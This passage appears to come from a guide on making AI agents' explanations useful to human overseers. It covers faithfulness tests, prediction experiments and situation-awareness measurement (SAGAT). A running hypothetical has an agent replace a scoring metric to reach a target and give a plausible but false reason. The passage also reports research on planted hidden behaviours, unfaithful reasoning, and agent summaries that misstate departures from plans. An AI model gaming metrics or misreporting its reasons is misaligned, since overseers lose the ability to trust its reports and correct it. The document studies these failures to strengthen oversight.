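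The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without using internal features. Tools that examined or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% with one group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse with the models that had the strongest training against confessing.

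The investigator didn't always work out what good evidence meant. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder gave it features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen's group used a method they call CHIVE to look for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, randomNum(10, 2), giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one when the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had caused it.

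Karvonen and colleagues used many such cases to test whether readouts of activations help to identify a cause. An AI investigator saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would affect the behaviour. Three kinds of readout, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its judgements. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. Only one kind was checked for whether it stated the connection between them, and it did so in just 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

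Readouts work better when researchers know what they want to detect. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted the use of planted hints at least as well as a model that read the full reasoning. This fits the findings on X-rays. Explanation methods are much better at confirming a problem that the overseer already suspects than at revealing a new one, and overseers of coding agents often don't have a particular problem in mind.

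### A plausible reason that is wrong

A "why" explanation fails most seriously when it gives a plausible reason that didn't drive the behaviour and makes the overseer more confident. Suppose the agent's user had also asked it to "get the score above 70%". The agent replaces exact match and writes, "Exact match was penalizing correct answers with different wording." This is true, and the user can confirm it in a minute by finding an example, but the example doesn't show whether the agent made the change for that reason or to raise the score.

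Running the agent again can separate the two. The numbers below are invented, but the method is the one CHIVE uses:

| What the agent receives | Runs in which it replaces the metric |
|---|---|
| The original request and data | 18 of 30 |
| The same request, with no reworded answers in the data | 17 of 30 |
| The same data, with no mention of 70% | 2 of 30 |

If the stated reason had been driving the behaviour, removing the reworded answers should have made a large difference, but the behaviour depended on the target. A user who believed the stated reason might keep setting targets, which would give the agent a motive to change metrics, and also tell it that it may change a metric whenever the old one is unfair.

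This failure is hard to notice because everything the user can easily check agrees with the reason. People also tend to stop looking once they have an answer. In the browser-agent study described earlier, reviewers became more confident in wrong results when they saw a checklist written from the agent's own account.

A model's reason for not following an instruction can look like good judgement. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to a source text. When the source was what the researchers call "opposing", Claude argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an answer that departed from it. On safety and social topics the figure was 96.7%. An overseer who read only the reasoning would see a responsible model, and would need the original instruction to realize that it had replaced the task with a different one.

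Training a model to explain itself doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Karvonen's group tried this, the explanations helped weaker AI readers predict the model's behaviour but misled stronger ones. The explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. We don't know whether people would respond the same way, but it would be unwise to assume that expert overseers are immune. Automatic detection also has limits. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metrics for spotting unfaithful reasoning fail where models are wrong.

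An overseer should be suspicious of an agent's stated reason if it would have justified the opposite action equally well, if the agent gives the same reason for very different actions, or if the agent gives a different reason when asked again. None of these signs proves that a reason is unfaithful.

### When an incomplete reason is useful

Some researchers think the hint experiments make stated reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so an account that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations help predict their behaviour, and similarly distinguishes omitting a factor that mattered from citing one that didn't.

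Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that failed to mention an influential hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced some of them. They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, more samples made little difference.

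The reply rebuts the claim that such reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, but it helps an overseer less than it may seem to. If a single explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81%. The overseer normally sees only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. The reasoning then contributes to the answer, but a person who reads it still doesn't learn about the hint.

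Whether an incomplete reason is enough depends on the user's decision. Omitting the target does no harm if the user will restore exact match regardless of the agent's motive, but the target is the most important fact if the user is deciding whether to let the agent edit scoring scripts in future.

Incomplete reasoning is also useful as evidence of trouble. The user learns much more from reading "switching the metric will get us past 70%" in the agent's reasoning than from finding nothing of the kind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes from earlier studies that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that must write out a long calculation is less able to leave out the steps that matter than one that quickly chooses between two scoring rules.

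Finally, reasons may help people most when the AI's answer is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant that gave either rough likelihoods or numerical ones with detailed justifications. The more detailed version improved performance especially when the diagnosis was uncertain. The experiment changed both the numbers and the reasons at once, so the numbers may have helped as much as the reasons.

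### Checks before trusting a "why" explanation

A designer can run most of these checks before any overseer sees the explanation:

1. **Change the stated cause and run the system again.** Then change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the target of 70%. Thirty runs of each version are enough to reveal a large effect. Karvonen's group counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as real and one of 15 or less as no effect, and left the cases in between out of their tests. One of their investigations cost about $1–2. A long agent run would cost more, but the designer can often restart from just before the decision instead of from the beginning.

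2. **Try the explanation method on a system without the fault.** If it also highlights the hospital tag for a model that ignores the tag, a highlighted tag means little.

3. **Plant a fault and don't tell the reviewers what it is.** Reviewers who know what they are looking for will make almost any method look good. The faults should include some that leave no obvious mark, as the blurred background did.

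4. **Compare the explanation with a good guess.** Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a readout of activations had suggested the cause of strange behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If reviewers do as well with only the trace, the explanation is costing them time and giving them nothing.

5. **Ask for the reason several times, and search the reasoning as well as the final message.** If one answer in ten mentions the target, the designer should find out whether the target matters.

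6. **Show some reviewers a false but plausible reason.** Ask them what caused the behaviour and how sure they are. If they are as confident as the reviewers who saw the true reason, their confidence says nothing about whether they have understood, and the interface needs to give them a way to test the reason for themselves.

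## Explanations that help overseers predict what the AI will do

Suppose the user knows about the new scoring rule, knows why the agent introduced it, and has put exact match back. Tomorrow she wants to give the agent another task. To decide how much freedom it should have, she has to predict its behaviour, which can mean three things:

- **The next action.** What will the agent do now if nobody intervenes? She needs to know this to decide whether to approve a step or stop the run.
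- **The action under changed conditions.** What would it do if she refused permission, or if the data were full of dates? She needs this to decide how to answer the agent's questions, and whether to trust it with a different task.
- **The conditions that produce a given action.** What would lead it to edit a scoring script again? She needs this to write its standing instructions and to choose which actions require approval.

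The last of these is the hardest, because one action can have several triggers. The invented reruns described earlier show the user that a target score makes the agent much more likely to replace the metric, but they don't rule out that a deadline or a failing test has the same effect.

Someone can be good at one prediction and bad at another. For example, an agent's to-do list makes its next step easy to predict, but it doesn't show what the agent will do if the user says no.

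### Five forms of explanation

| Form | What the user might see | Prediction it mainly supports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated plan** | "Next: edit the scoring script, then run the evaluation" | Next action | The agent departs from the plan |
| **Counterfactual example** | "Without the target, I would have kept exact match" | Changed conditions | It covers one change and says nothing of others |
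| **Selected episodes** | Three past tasks in which the agent changed a test or a metric | Changed conditions | The new task resembles none of them |
| **General rule** | "Asks before deleting files" | All three | The rule has unstated exceptions |
| **Warning about a likely failure** | "Sometimes changes the metric when given a target score" | Conditions that produce an action | Nobody has seen the failure yet |

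For simple systems, software can search for counterfactual examples. It makes small changes to an input until the output flips, then shows the user the version with the fewest changes. In the earlier attribution example, deleting "Signed" from the wrong answer "Signed 15 March" lowers its similarity from 0.90 to 0.70, so the rule now rejects it. The user learns that a word unrelated to the date can determine whether the rule accepts a wrong date.

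A set of selected episodes is often called a *policy summary*, a policy being whatever determines the system's action in each situation. The difficulty is choosing the episodes. One approach for systems that assign a value to each action is to pick the moments when the choice matters most:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

On flat ground, the planetary rover's best option might be worth 4 points and its worst 2, a difference that gives the moment an importance of 2. At the edge of a crater, the options might be worth 4 and −100, for an importance of 104, so the engineer should see the crater example. A coding agent doesn't usually supply values like these, so its designer needs another rule for choosing what to show, such as picking the actions that would have been hardest to undo.

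### Trends and plans in the cockpit

Pilots and plant operators have long had displays that help them predict what will happen next. Many airliners show a trend arrow beside the airspeed, pointing to the speed the aircraft will reach in about ten seconds if it keeps gaining or losing speed at the current rate. Control room displays plot recent readings, so if a tank is 70% full and filling by two percentage points a minute, the operator can see that it will reach 90% in ten minutes.

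These displays project current changes forward, whereas a route drawn on a navigation display shows what the computer has been programmed to do. The 737 crew described earlier had a display showing where their descent would begin, but the aircraft stayed level and lost speed. A speed trend would have pointed downwards as this happened. Having both kinds of display is useful because a disagreement between them is a warning.

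A display can show a system's current setting without showing what the system will do next. In the 747 experiment described earlier, the display named the vertical navigation mode, but the pilots had to work out what that mode would make the plane do, and only four of the twenty made sure they had the right mode in time. The experiment didn't include a predictor display, so we can't tell how many more pilots one would have helped.

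Coding agents often have a to-do list, which is the equivalent of the drawn route. The trend arrow is harder to copy because an aircraft can't slow from 210 knots to 100 in a second, but an agent that has edited ten files in a row can delete the eleventh. Extrapolation works better for quantities that build up gradually. If an agent has spent $12 in 20 minutes, a display can reasonably project $36 for the hour. The display could also show how many of the agent's recent actions were in its plan, which would serve the same purpose as showing where the route and trend disagree.

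The timing of such information matters too. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews studies of self-driving cars. In one study, drivers preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. Another found that constant explanations could overload drivers. The timing drivers prefer isn't necessarily what helps them predict what the car will do, but an explanation given after an action can't help them predict that action.

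### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers measure prediction with two tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the system's output for a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models.

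Neither test covers the conditions that would produce a given action. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested testing this by having people edit an input to change the output. But Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict the effect of ready-made edits, because that was easier to do at scale. The experiments below all do something similar, so they provide little evidence about predicting which conditions would produce an action, which an overseer needs to do when writing an agent's standing instructions.

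The usual measure of an explanation is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The choice of test cases can make this number uninformative. Suppose an agent asks for permission before 90 of every 100 consequential actions. A person who knows only that it usually asks can answer "asks" every time and score 90%. An explanation could then add at most 10 points, even though the ten cases this person misses, where the agent acts without asking, are the ones an overseer most needs to foresee.

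The evaluator should therefore use a balanced set, with 50 cases in which the agent asked and 50 in which it didn't. Finding 50 cases in which it didn't ask would take about 500 ordinary cases. With the balanced set, a person who always answers "asks" scores 50%. If people get 58% right without the explanation and 71% with it, the gain is 13 percentage points.

The 71% doesn't measure how often these people would be right in everyday use, where the agent asks in 90 of 100 cases. Suppose they correctly predict 70% of the cases in which it asks and 72% of those in which it doesn't. In 100 everyday cases, they would correctly predict 63 of the 90 and about 7 of the other 10, or 70 in total. Someone who always answered "asks" would be right 90 times but would foresee none of the ten actions that the agent takes without asking.

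### Tests with classifiers

Hase and Bansal gave both tests to 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one for whether a film review was positive and one for whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For forward simulation, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted the effect of an edit before and after seeing an explanation of the original output.

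The classifier got half of the cases in the forward test wrong, so students couldn't succeed by working out the correct answer. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the output unchanged.

Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Of the five kinds of explanation, only two produced a clear gain anywhere:

- LIME, the attribution method described earlier, raised accuracy by 11 points on incomes, with a margin of error of about 9 points. On reviews, the gain was only 1 point.
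- Showing the most similar example the model had learned, called a prototype, raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, again with a margin of about 9. In forward simulation, accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, some of which used the same responses. About one in twenty would pass their threshold for a clear result by chance, so two successes are weak evidence. Combining four kinds of explanation didn't clearly help either, though students rated the combination among the best. In general, you couldn't tell from the students' ratings which explanations had helped them predict what the model would do.

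*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five images with the model's answers, predicted its answers to seven new images, and repeated this twice with different images. Some participants also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer, but only on the images they learned from. A different group saw each kind of heatmap. This avoided one weakness of Hase and Bansal's design, in which people may improve simply because they are doing the task a second time.

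The table gives accuracy in the last of the three rounds:

| Task | No heatmap | Best of six kinds of heatmap | Heatmap made without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 63% | 84% | 61% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Two species of fox | 59% | 63% | 49% |

Over all three rounds, some of the heatmaps clearly helped with the huskies and leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The last column is a check on whether people try harder when they see any extra picture, and they don't seem to.

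The husky model had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass. A heatmap that highlights the background shows this almost immediately. With the foxes, a heatmap might highlight the ears, but the person still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which supports this account. They also found that standard scores for how well a heatmap reflects the model did not predict whether it helped people.

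Verbal explanations can have the same problem. If an agent says, "I changed the metric because of the reference answers," the user learns that the reason involves the reference answers, but can't predict what the agent will do with new ones without knowing what was wrong with the old ones.

### When language models explain themselves

A language model's explanation of one answer can seem to apply to many other cases. If it says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) tested such expectations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Online workers who had passed an exam read an explanation and inferred how the model would answer related questions. GPT-4 also made these inferences in place of the workers, and on factual questions it agreed with them about as much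 as they agreed with one another.

When there were two possible answers, the inferences were right about 80% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but answered no when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there. Explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to better predictions.

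Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predicted without the explanation, so the 80% figure doesn't show that the explanations improved prediction. They also left out questions that the explanation didn't settle, so they scored each explanation for *generality*, the variety of questions it covers. A designer writing rules about an agent faces the same trade-off between generality and accuracy. "Asks before doing anything irreversible" covers far more cases than "asks before deleting files in the data folder", but probably has more exceptions.

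*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs, which nobody could predict word for word. Annotators used an explanation to infer what the output for a new input would contain, such as a quotation in a news summary, and checked how many of these expected items appeared. They found 81–89% of them in news summaries but only 51–59% in medical suggestions. A model can apply the same approach to every news story, whereas medical advice depends on each patient's symptoms.

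In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) directly measured how much explanations help people predict a model's answers. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

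The volunteers' notes help explain the small gain. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. For example, one person read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

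Hong and Roth also had two language models do the predicting. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of the gain may have come from explanations making the models more willing to answer, since they, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a gain for language models is poor evidence of a gain for people.

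The broadest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Five language models predicted how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer 7,000 altered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease if their age is changed. Explanations from each of the 18 models made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

The researchers also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

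normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

For the permission example, this is 13 ÷ 42, or 31%. The 18 models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. Even a perfect explanation couldn't reach 100% for a model that gives different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations reached 36%.

A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one from another model that had given the same answer, with a normalized gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. This could mean that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But Karvonen's group found no sign of this when they trained models to predict their own behaviour, so the question remains open.

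Karvonen and colleagues found that this training did make models much better at saying whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed what they did, even in conversations from a source they hadn't trained on. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations. An overseer might therefore get a useful prediction by asking the agent or a strong outside model a precise question, instead of asking for a general explanation and working out the answer from it.

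As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can also make the edit and see what happens. If our user can rerun the agent on a copy of the project, she doesn't need to ask whether it would have kept exact match without the target. Predictions are most valuable when a trial is too expensive or when nobody could undo what the agent does.

### Explanations that give away the answer

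An explanation can score well in a simulation test just by containing the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that was asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that the runners are likely to be exhausted. A reader can name the model's answer from this explanation, but learns nothing that would help predict its answer to the next question.

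Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. The observer was mostly a language model, although they checked its results against people's. By this definition, even human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. It does make the gain hard to interpret, so they calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and take the average of the two:

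adjusted gain = (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking) ÷ 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 don't leak it and have no effect. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. The adjusted gain is the simple average of the two groups' gains, (20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10 points. Looking at the groups separately shows that the whole benefit came from the explanations that leaked.

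Another solution is to test people on cases for which they have seen no explanation, as Colin and colleagues did by removing the heatmaps.

A stated plan is meant to reveal what the agent will do next. If the agent writes "I will ask before editing the scoring script", almost everyone will predict that it will ask. That tells the user what they want to know about the next action, as long as the agent keeps to its plan. But a near-perfect score on this prediction doesn't show that the user knows when the agent asks in general. To find that out, the evaluator has to test predictions about files the plan doesn't mention.

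### Plans and principles that the agent abandons

A language model produces each action from everything in its context, and its stated plan is only one part of that. If a test fails halfway through, or a file contains something unexpected, the agent may do something else without revising the plan. This is often right, because a plan written before the agent has read the code is partly guesswork. But the user's prediction is now wrong, and nothing on the screen shows it. The agent's final summary may not show it either, since the summaries that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied tended to resemble the plan even when the work had departed from it.

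General principles can fail in the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which a self-driving car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the principle would have confidently predicted that it would stay on course again. Explanations misled all five predicting models at once in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. So even when explanations improve predictions on average, they can make an overseer's prediction worse in a particular case.

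The simplest way for designers to deal with abandoned plans is to have software compare each action with the plan and alert the user when they differ. The agent can also include conditions in the plan, such as "if the score is still below 70% after this change, I will stop and ask". This lets the user predict what the agent will do if conditions change, as well as its next step. A display could also show the agent's record, such as "In the last 50 tasks, this agent edited files outside its plan 12 times."

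The most reliable option is to make the plan binding. If the software blocks edits to any file the plan doesn't list until the user approves them, the user no longer has to predict whether the agent will edit only the listed files. The block has to cover every way of changing a file, including commands that do so indirectly, or the user will wrongly assume that unlisted files are protected. Blocking also sometimes interrupts the user, so it makes most sense for files such as scoring scripts, where an unexpected change would be serious and the agent rarely needs to make one.

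### Behaviour outside the tested cases

An explanation that helps an overseer predict the AI's behavior in a test may not help with the cases the overseer meets later. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts for making models' reasoning more useful for prediction. It improved results by 35 points on questions containing planted hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the average normalized gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes diagnoses. The altered questions in that study differed from the originals in at most two details, whereas one coding task may differ from the next in dozens.

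Rules can stop applying after a much smaller change. One method that Hase and Bansal tested produces rules of the form "if the review contains this word, the model will almost certainly call it positive". For one film review, the word was "bittersweet". The edited version replaced it with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model's answer switched to negative. The rule was still true, but it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help the students predict the model's answer to the edited version.

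Conditions can shift in more ways when the AI is an agent. Suppose the rule "asks before changing a test" comes from 200 short tasks that people ran during the day. A user now starts a nine-hour run and goes to bed. Nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, and after the first one goes unanswered, it may learn that asking doesn't get the work done. None of the 200 tasks shows what it does next. The company behind the agent may also have replaced the underlying model since those tasks were run, which could make every episode in a policy summary out of date.

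A designer can't test every condition, but can state which ones were tested. "Asked before changing a test in 46 of 50 tasks, all under an hour, with a user present" is more useful to this user than "asks before changing tests", because she can see that her own run is different. Software can make some of these comparisons for her by checking whether a new task is longer than the tested ones, uses a tool they didn't, or runs on a newer model. When it finds a difference, it should withdraw the prediction rather than repeat it with a small disclaimer. The user can then try the agent on a copy of the project, or restrict what it can change overnight.

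## Testing each level separately

Forward simulation tests only projection. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests all three levels in one sitting. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an early study that used SAGAT to compare old and new electronics for combat aircraft. The new targeting system made people better at finding enemy aircraft. An evaluator can use SAGAT in the same way to compare two explanations of an AI agent.

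### The procedure

1. **Derive the questions from the task analysis.** Each item of information that the overseer needs becomes a question with a correct answer.
2. **Run a realistic task.** The participants do their normal work with the display under test, usually in a simulator.
3. **Freeze the task at random times.** If people know when a stop is coming, they can prepare for it.
4. **Blank the display.** The test is meant to find out what people know at that moment, and they could look up many of the answers.
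5. **Ask questions at each level.** The full set would take too long, so each stop uses a sample.
6. **Score the answers against the true state at the moment of the freeze.** A log can supply many of the correct answers, and experts who know the whole situation can supply others.

The task then resumes until the next stop. Afterwards, the evaluator compares the scores of people who used different displays, or the scores the same people got with each display.

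Suppose that our user asked for a score above 70%, the agent has just reported 72%, and the evaluator freezes the run. The questions could be:

| Level | Question | Possible answers | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | What makes an answer count as correct in the latest score? | It is identical to the reference; it is identical apart from capitals and punctuation; its meaning is close enough; it contains the reference | The scoring script at the time of the freeze |
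| | What is the agent doing now? | Editing the program; editing a test; running the evaluation; waiting for a reply | The trace |
| **Comprehension** | The score rose from 61% to 72%. How many of those points came from better answers? | 1 or 2; about 5; about 8; all 11 | Both programs, scored under both rules |
| | Which part of your request has done most to shape the agent's changes? | The request for better answers; the target of 70%; the instruction to keep the tests passing; the time limit | Reruns with each part removed |
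| **Projection** | What will the agent do next? | Edit the program; run the evaluation again; ask a question; finish and report | Several reruns from the same point |
| | The reference is "14 March" and the program answers "15 March". How will the script mark it? | Correct; wrong; half right; left for a person to decide | Running the script |

None of these questions reveals that the scoring rule has changed. The last one might make people suspicious, though, so it should come at the end. The first comprehension question is about significance and the second is about cause.

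An agent may act differently each time it continues from the same point, so the evaluator should rerun it several times to find the correct answer to the question about its next step. If the agent finishes and reports in 17 of 20 reruns, "finish and report" is the correct answer. If the reruns split evenly between two actions, the evaluator should drop the question, since even a perfectly informed person could only guess.

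Unlike incident reports, this kind of test can measure how many of the people who notice a change also understand it. The evaluator counts how many of the participants who answered the first question correctly also knew that only one or two points came from better answers. Some will have guessed the first answer, so it is cleaner to tell half of the participants about the new rule at the start. If those participants still answer "all 11", making the notice more prominent won't help.

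### A robot with three displays

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) used SAGAT to compare three ways of showing people how a robot makes decisions. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a robot worked on a house with 89 pieces. The robot gathered wood and stone and made items such as planks and axes, and the person did the building. The robot used two decision trees, which are charts of tests where each path ends in an answer, and each tree had only four endpoints. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used this to choose the robot's next action.

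Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions, in random order. They didn't play, so their position was fairly close to an overseer's. They could always see the game from both the person's and the robot's point of view. The conditions differed in what else was on the screen:

- **No explanation.**
- **Status phrases.** A few words gave the current result of each tree, meaning what the robot thought the person was doing and what it had decided to do.
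- **Decision trees.** The screen showed the trees themselves, with the active path highlighted.

The experimenters stopped the game every two minutes, five times per condition, and asked three multiple-choice questions at each level.

| Level | Example of a question | Status phrases compared with no explanation | Decision trees compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
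| **Comprehension** | True or false: the robot uses the amount of wood in the chest when making a decision | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| **Projection** | What must be true for the robot to craft a pickaxe? | No significant difference | Higher (p < 0.05) |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect.) Decision trees also led to better comprehension than status phrases did. The effect on projection was modest, and the published statistics imply that the choice of display accounted for about 8% of the variation in projection scores, after excluding stable differences between people.

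The pattern fits the idea that each level needs its own information. A status phrase gives the robot's current decision but not the conditions that would change it, and people who saw only the phrases didn't clearly get better at prediction. The questions in Paleja and colleagues' supplement show more precisely what improved and what the test could have missed.

Paleja and colleagues conclude that the two views of the game were enough for perception. That may be right, but 10 of the 12 perception questions were about quantities of wood, stone or building pieces. Only two were about what the person or the robot was doing, which the status phrases described. The phrases could have helped people with those two questions without changing the total score much.

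The 17 comprehension questions asked which actions the robot's current strategy allowed and which facts it used. None asked what the robot's behaviour meant for getting the house built. The experiment shows that explanations can help people understand the cause of an action, but it didn't test whether people understand the action's significance.

Five of the six projection questions asked what would make the robot do something. The experiments with classifiers mostly left out this kind of prediction, so the result is a useful addition. However, the decision tree showed the required conditions almost directly, and it described completely and accurately how the robot chose its actions. A tree with four endpoints can't do the same for a language model. The result probably applies better to simple rules that software enforces, such as which files an agent may edit without approval, than to an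 agent's behaviour in general.

The experiment also departed from the standard procedure by stopping at fixed times, so participants could learn when the next stop was due. They could also learn what to look for, because only six projection questions filled 45 places across the three conditions, and each came up 7.5 times on average. This predictability may have made the trees seem more useful than they would be to someone who wasn't expecting a test.

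### What three questions per level can show

Three questions per level are enough to compare displays if many people answer them at several stops. In the Minecraft experiment, each of the 48 people gave 15 answers per level in each condition, for a total of 720 answers per level in each condition.

Short tests are much less informative about one person than about a group. Someone who knows nothing has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all three answers correctly on a test of three four-choice questions, and a 1 in 8 chance if the questions are true-or-false. Even 15 questions give only a rough estimate. A person who would get 55% of four-choice questions right in the long run could easily get six to ten of the 15 right. An employer shouldn't use a test this short to decide who is fit to oversee an agent.

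A small sample can also miss the fact that matters most. If one of 12 perception questions is about the scoring rule, and each person gets three at random, only a quarter of them will be asked about it at any given stop. Those who get it wrong lose no more credit than they would for miscounting the edited files. The evaluator should ask everyone the most important question and report those answers separately. Each person should get it only once, because it will draw their attention to the scoring rule for the rest of the run.

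### Scoring the answers

Suppose that one group of overseers uses an agent's ordinary summary and another uses a new version. They answer four-choice comprehension questions, and the first group gets 55% right and the second 70%. Someone who guessed every time would get about 25%, so the evaluator corrects for this:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

- Ordinary summary: (55 − 25) ÷ 75 = 40%
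- New summary: (70 − 25) ÷ 75 = 60%

A person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the other 60% will get a quarter of those guesses right. That adds 15 points and gives the observed score of 55%.

The correction matters most when levels use different kinds of question. The comprehension questions about the Minecraft robot were true or false, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the other questions offered four choices, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 70% on true-or-false questions corrects to (70 − 50) ÷ 50 = 40%, the same corrected score as 55% on four-choice questions.

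The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but people with a false belief don't. If all the overseers think that the script still uses exact match, they will all say that it marks "15 March" wrong and score 0%, which corrects to −33%. A score well below zero is a sign that people have been misled. An "I don't know" option also helps to distinguish people who hold a false belief from those who don't know the answer.

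Evaluators should never average the three levels. Suppose the new summary puts the agent's changes at the top and leaves out its plan. The corrected scores (again invented) might be:

| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| New summary | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

The new summary helped people notice what the agent had done but made them worse at predicting what it would do, so the designer should probably keep the list of changes and put the plan back. If the designer looked only at the average, they would conclude that the summary made no difference.

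A score is meaningful only when compared with the score that another group, or the same group with another display, gets on the same questions. The evaluator could lower the perception score at will by asking for the exact number of edited lines, so the table doesn't show that users of the ordinary summary are worse at perception than at projection.

### Freezing the task or asking while it runs

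The most common objections to SAGAT are that freezing a task disrupts it and that the questions test memory. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), keeps the task running and the display visible. The person gets an alert that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. Since they can look up the answer, the score depends on how long they take to answer correctly. The idea is that someone who knows where to find a fact quickly has a useful kind of awareness even without remembering it.

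Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, gives her figures:

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected an expected difference in awareness | 85.5% (of 152 studies) | 64% |
| Studies in which the method harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

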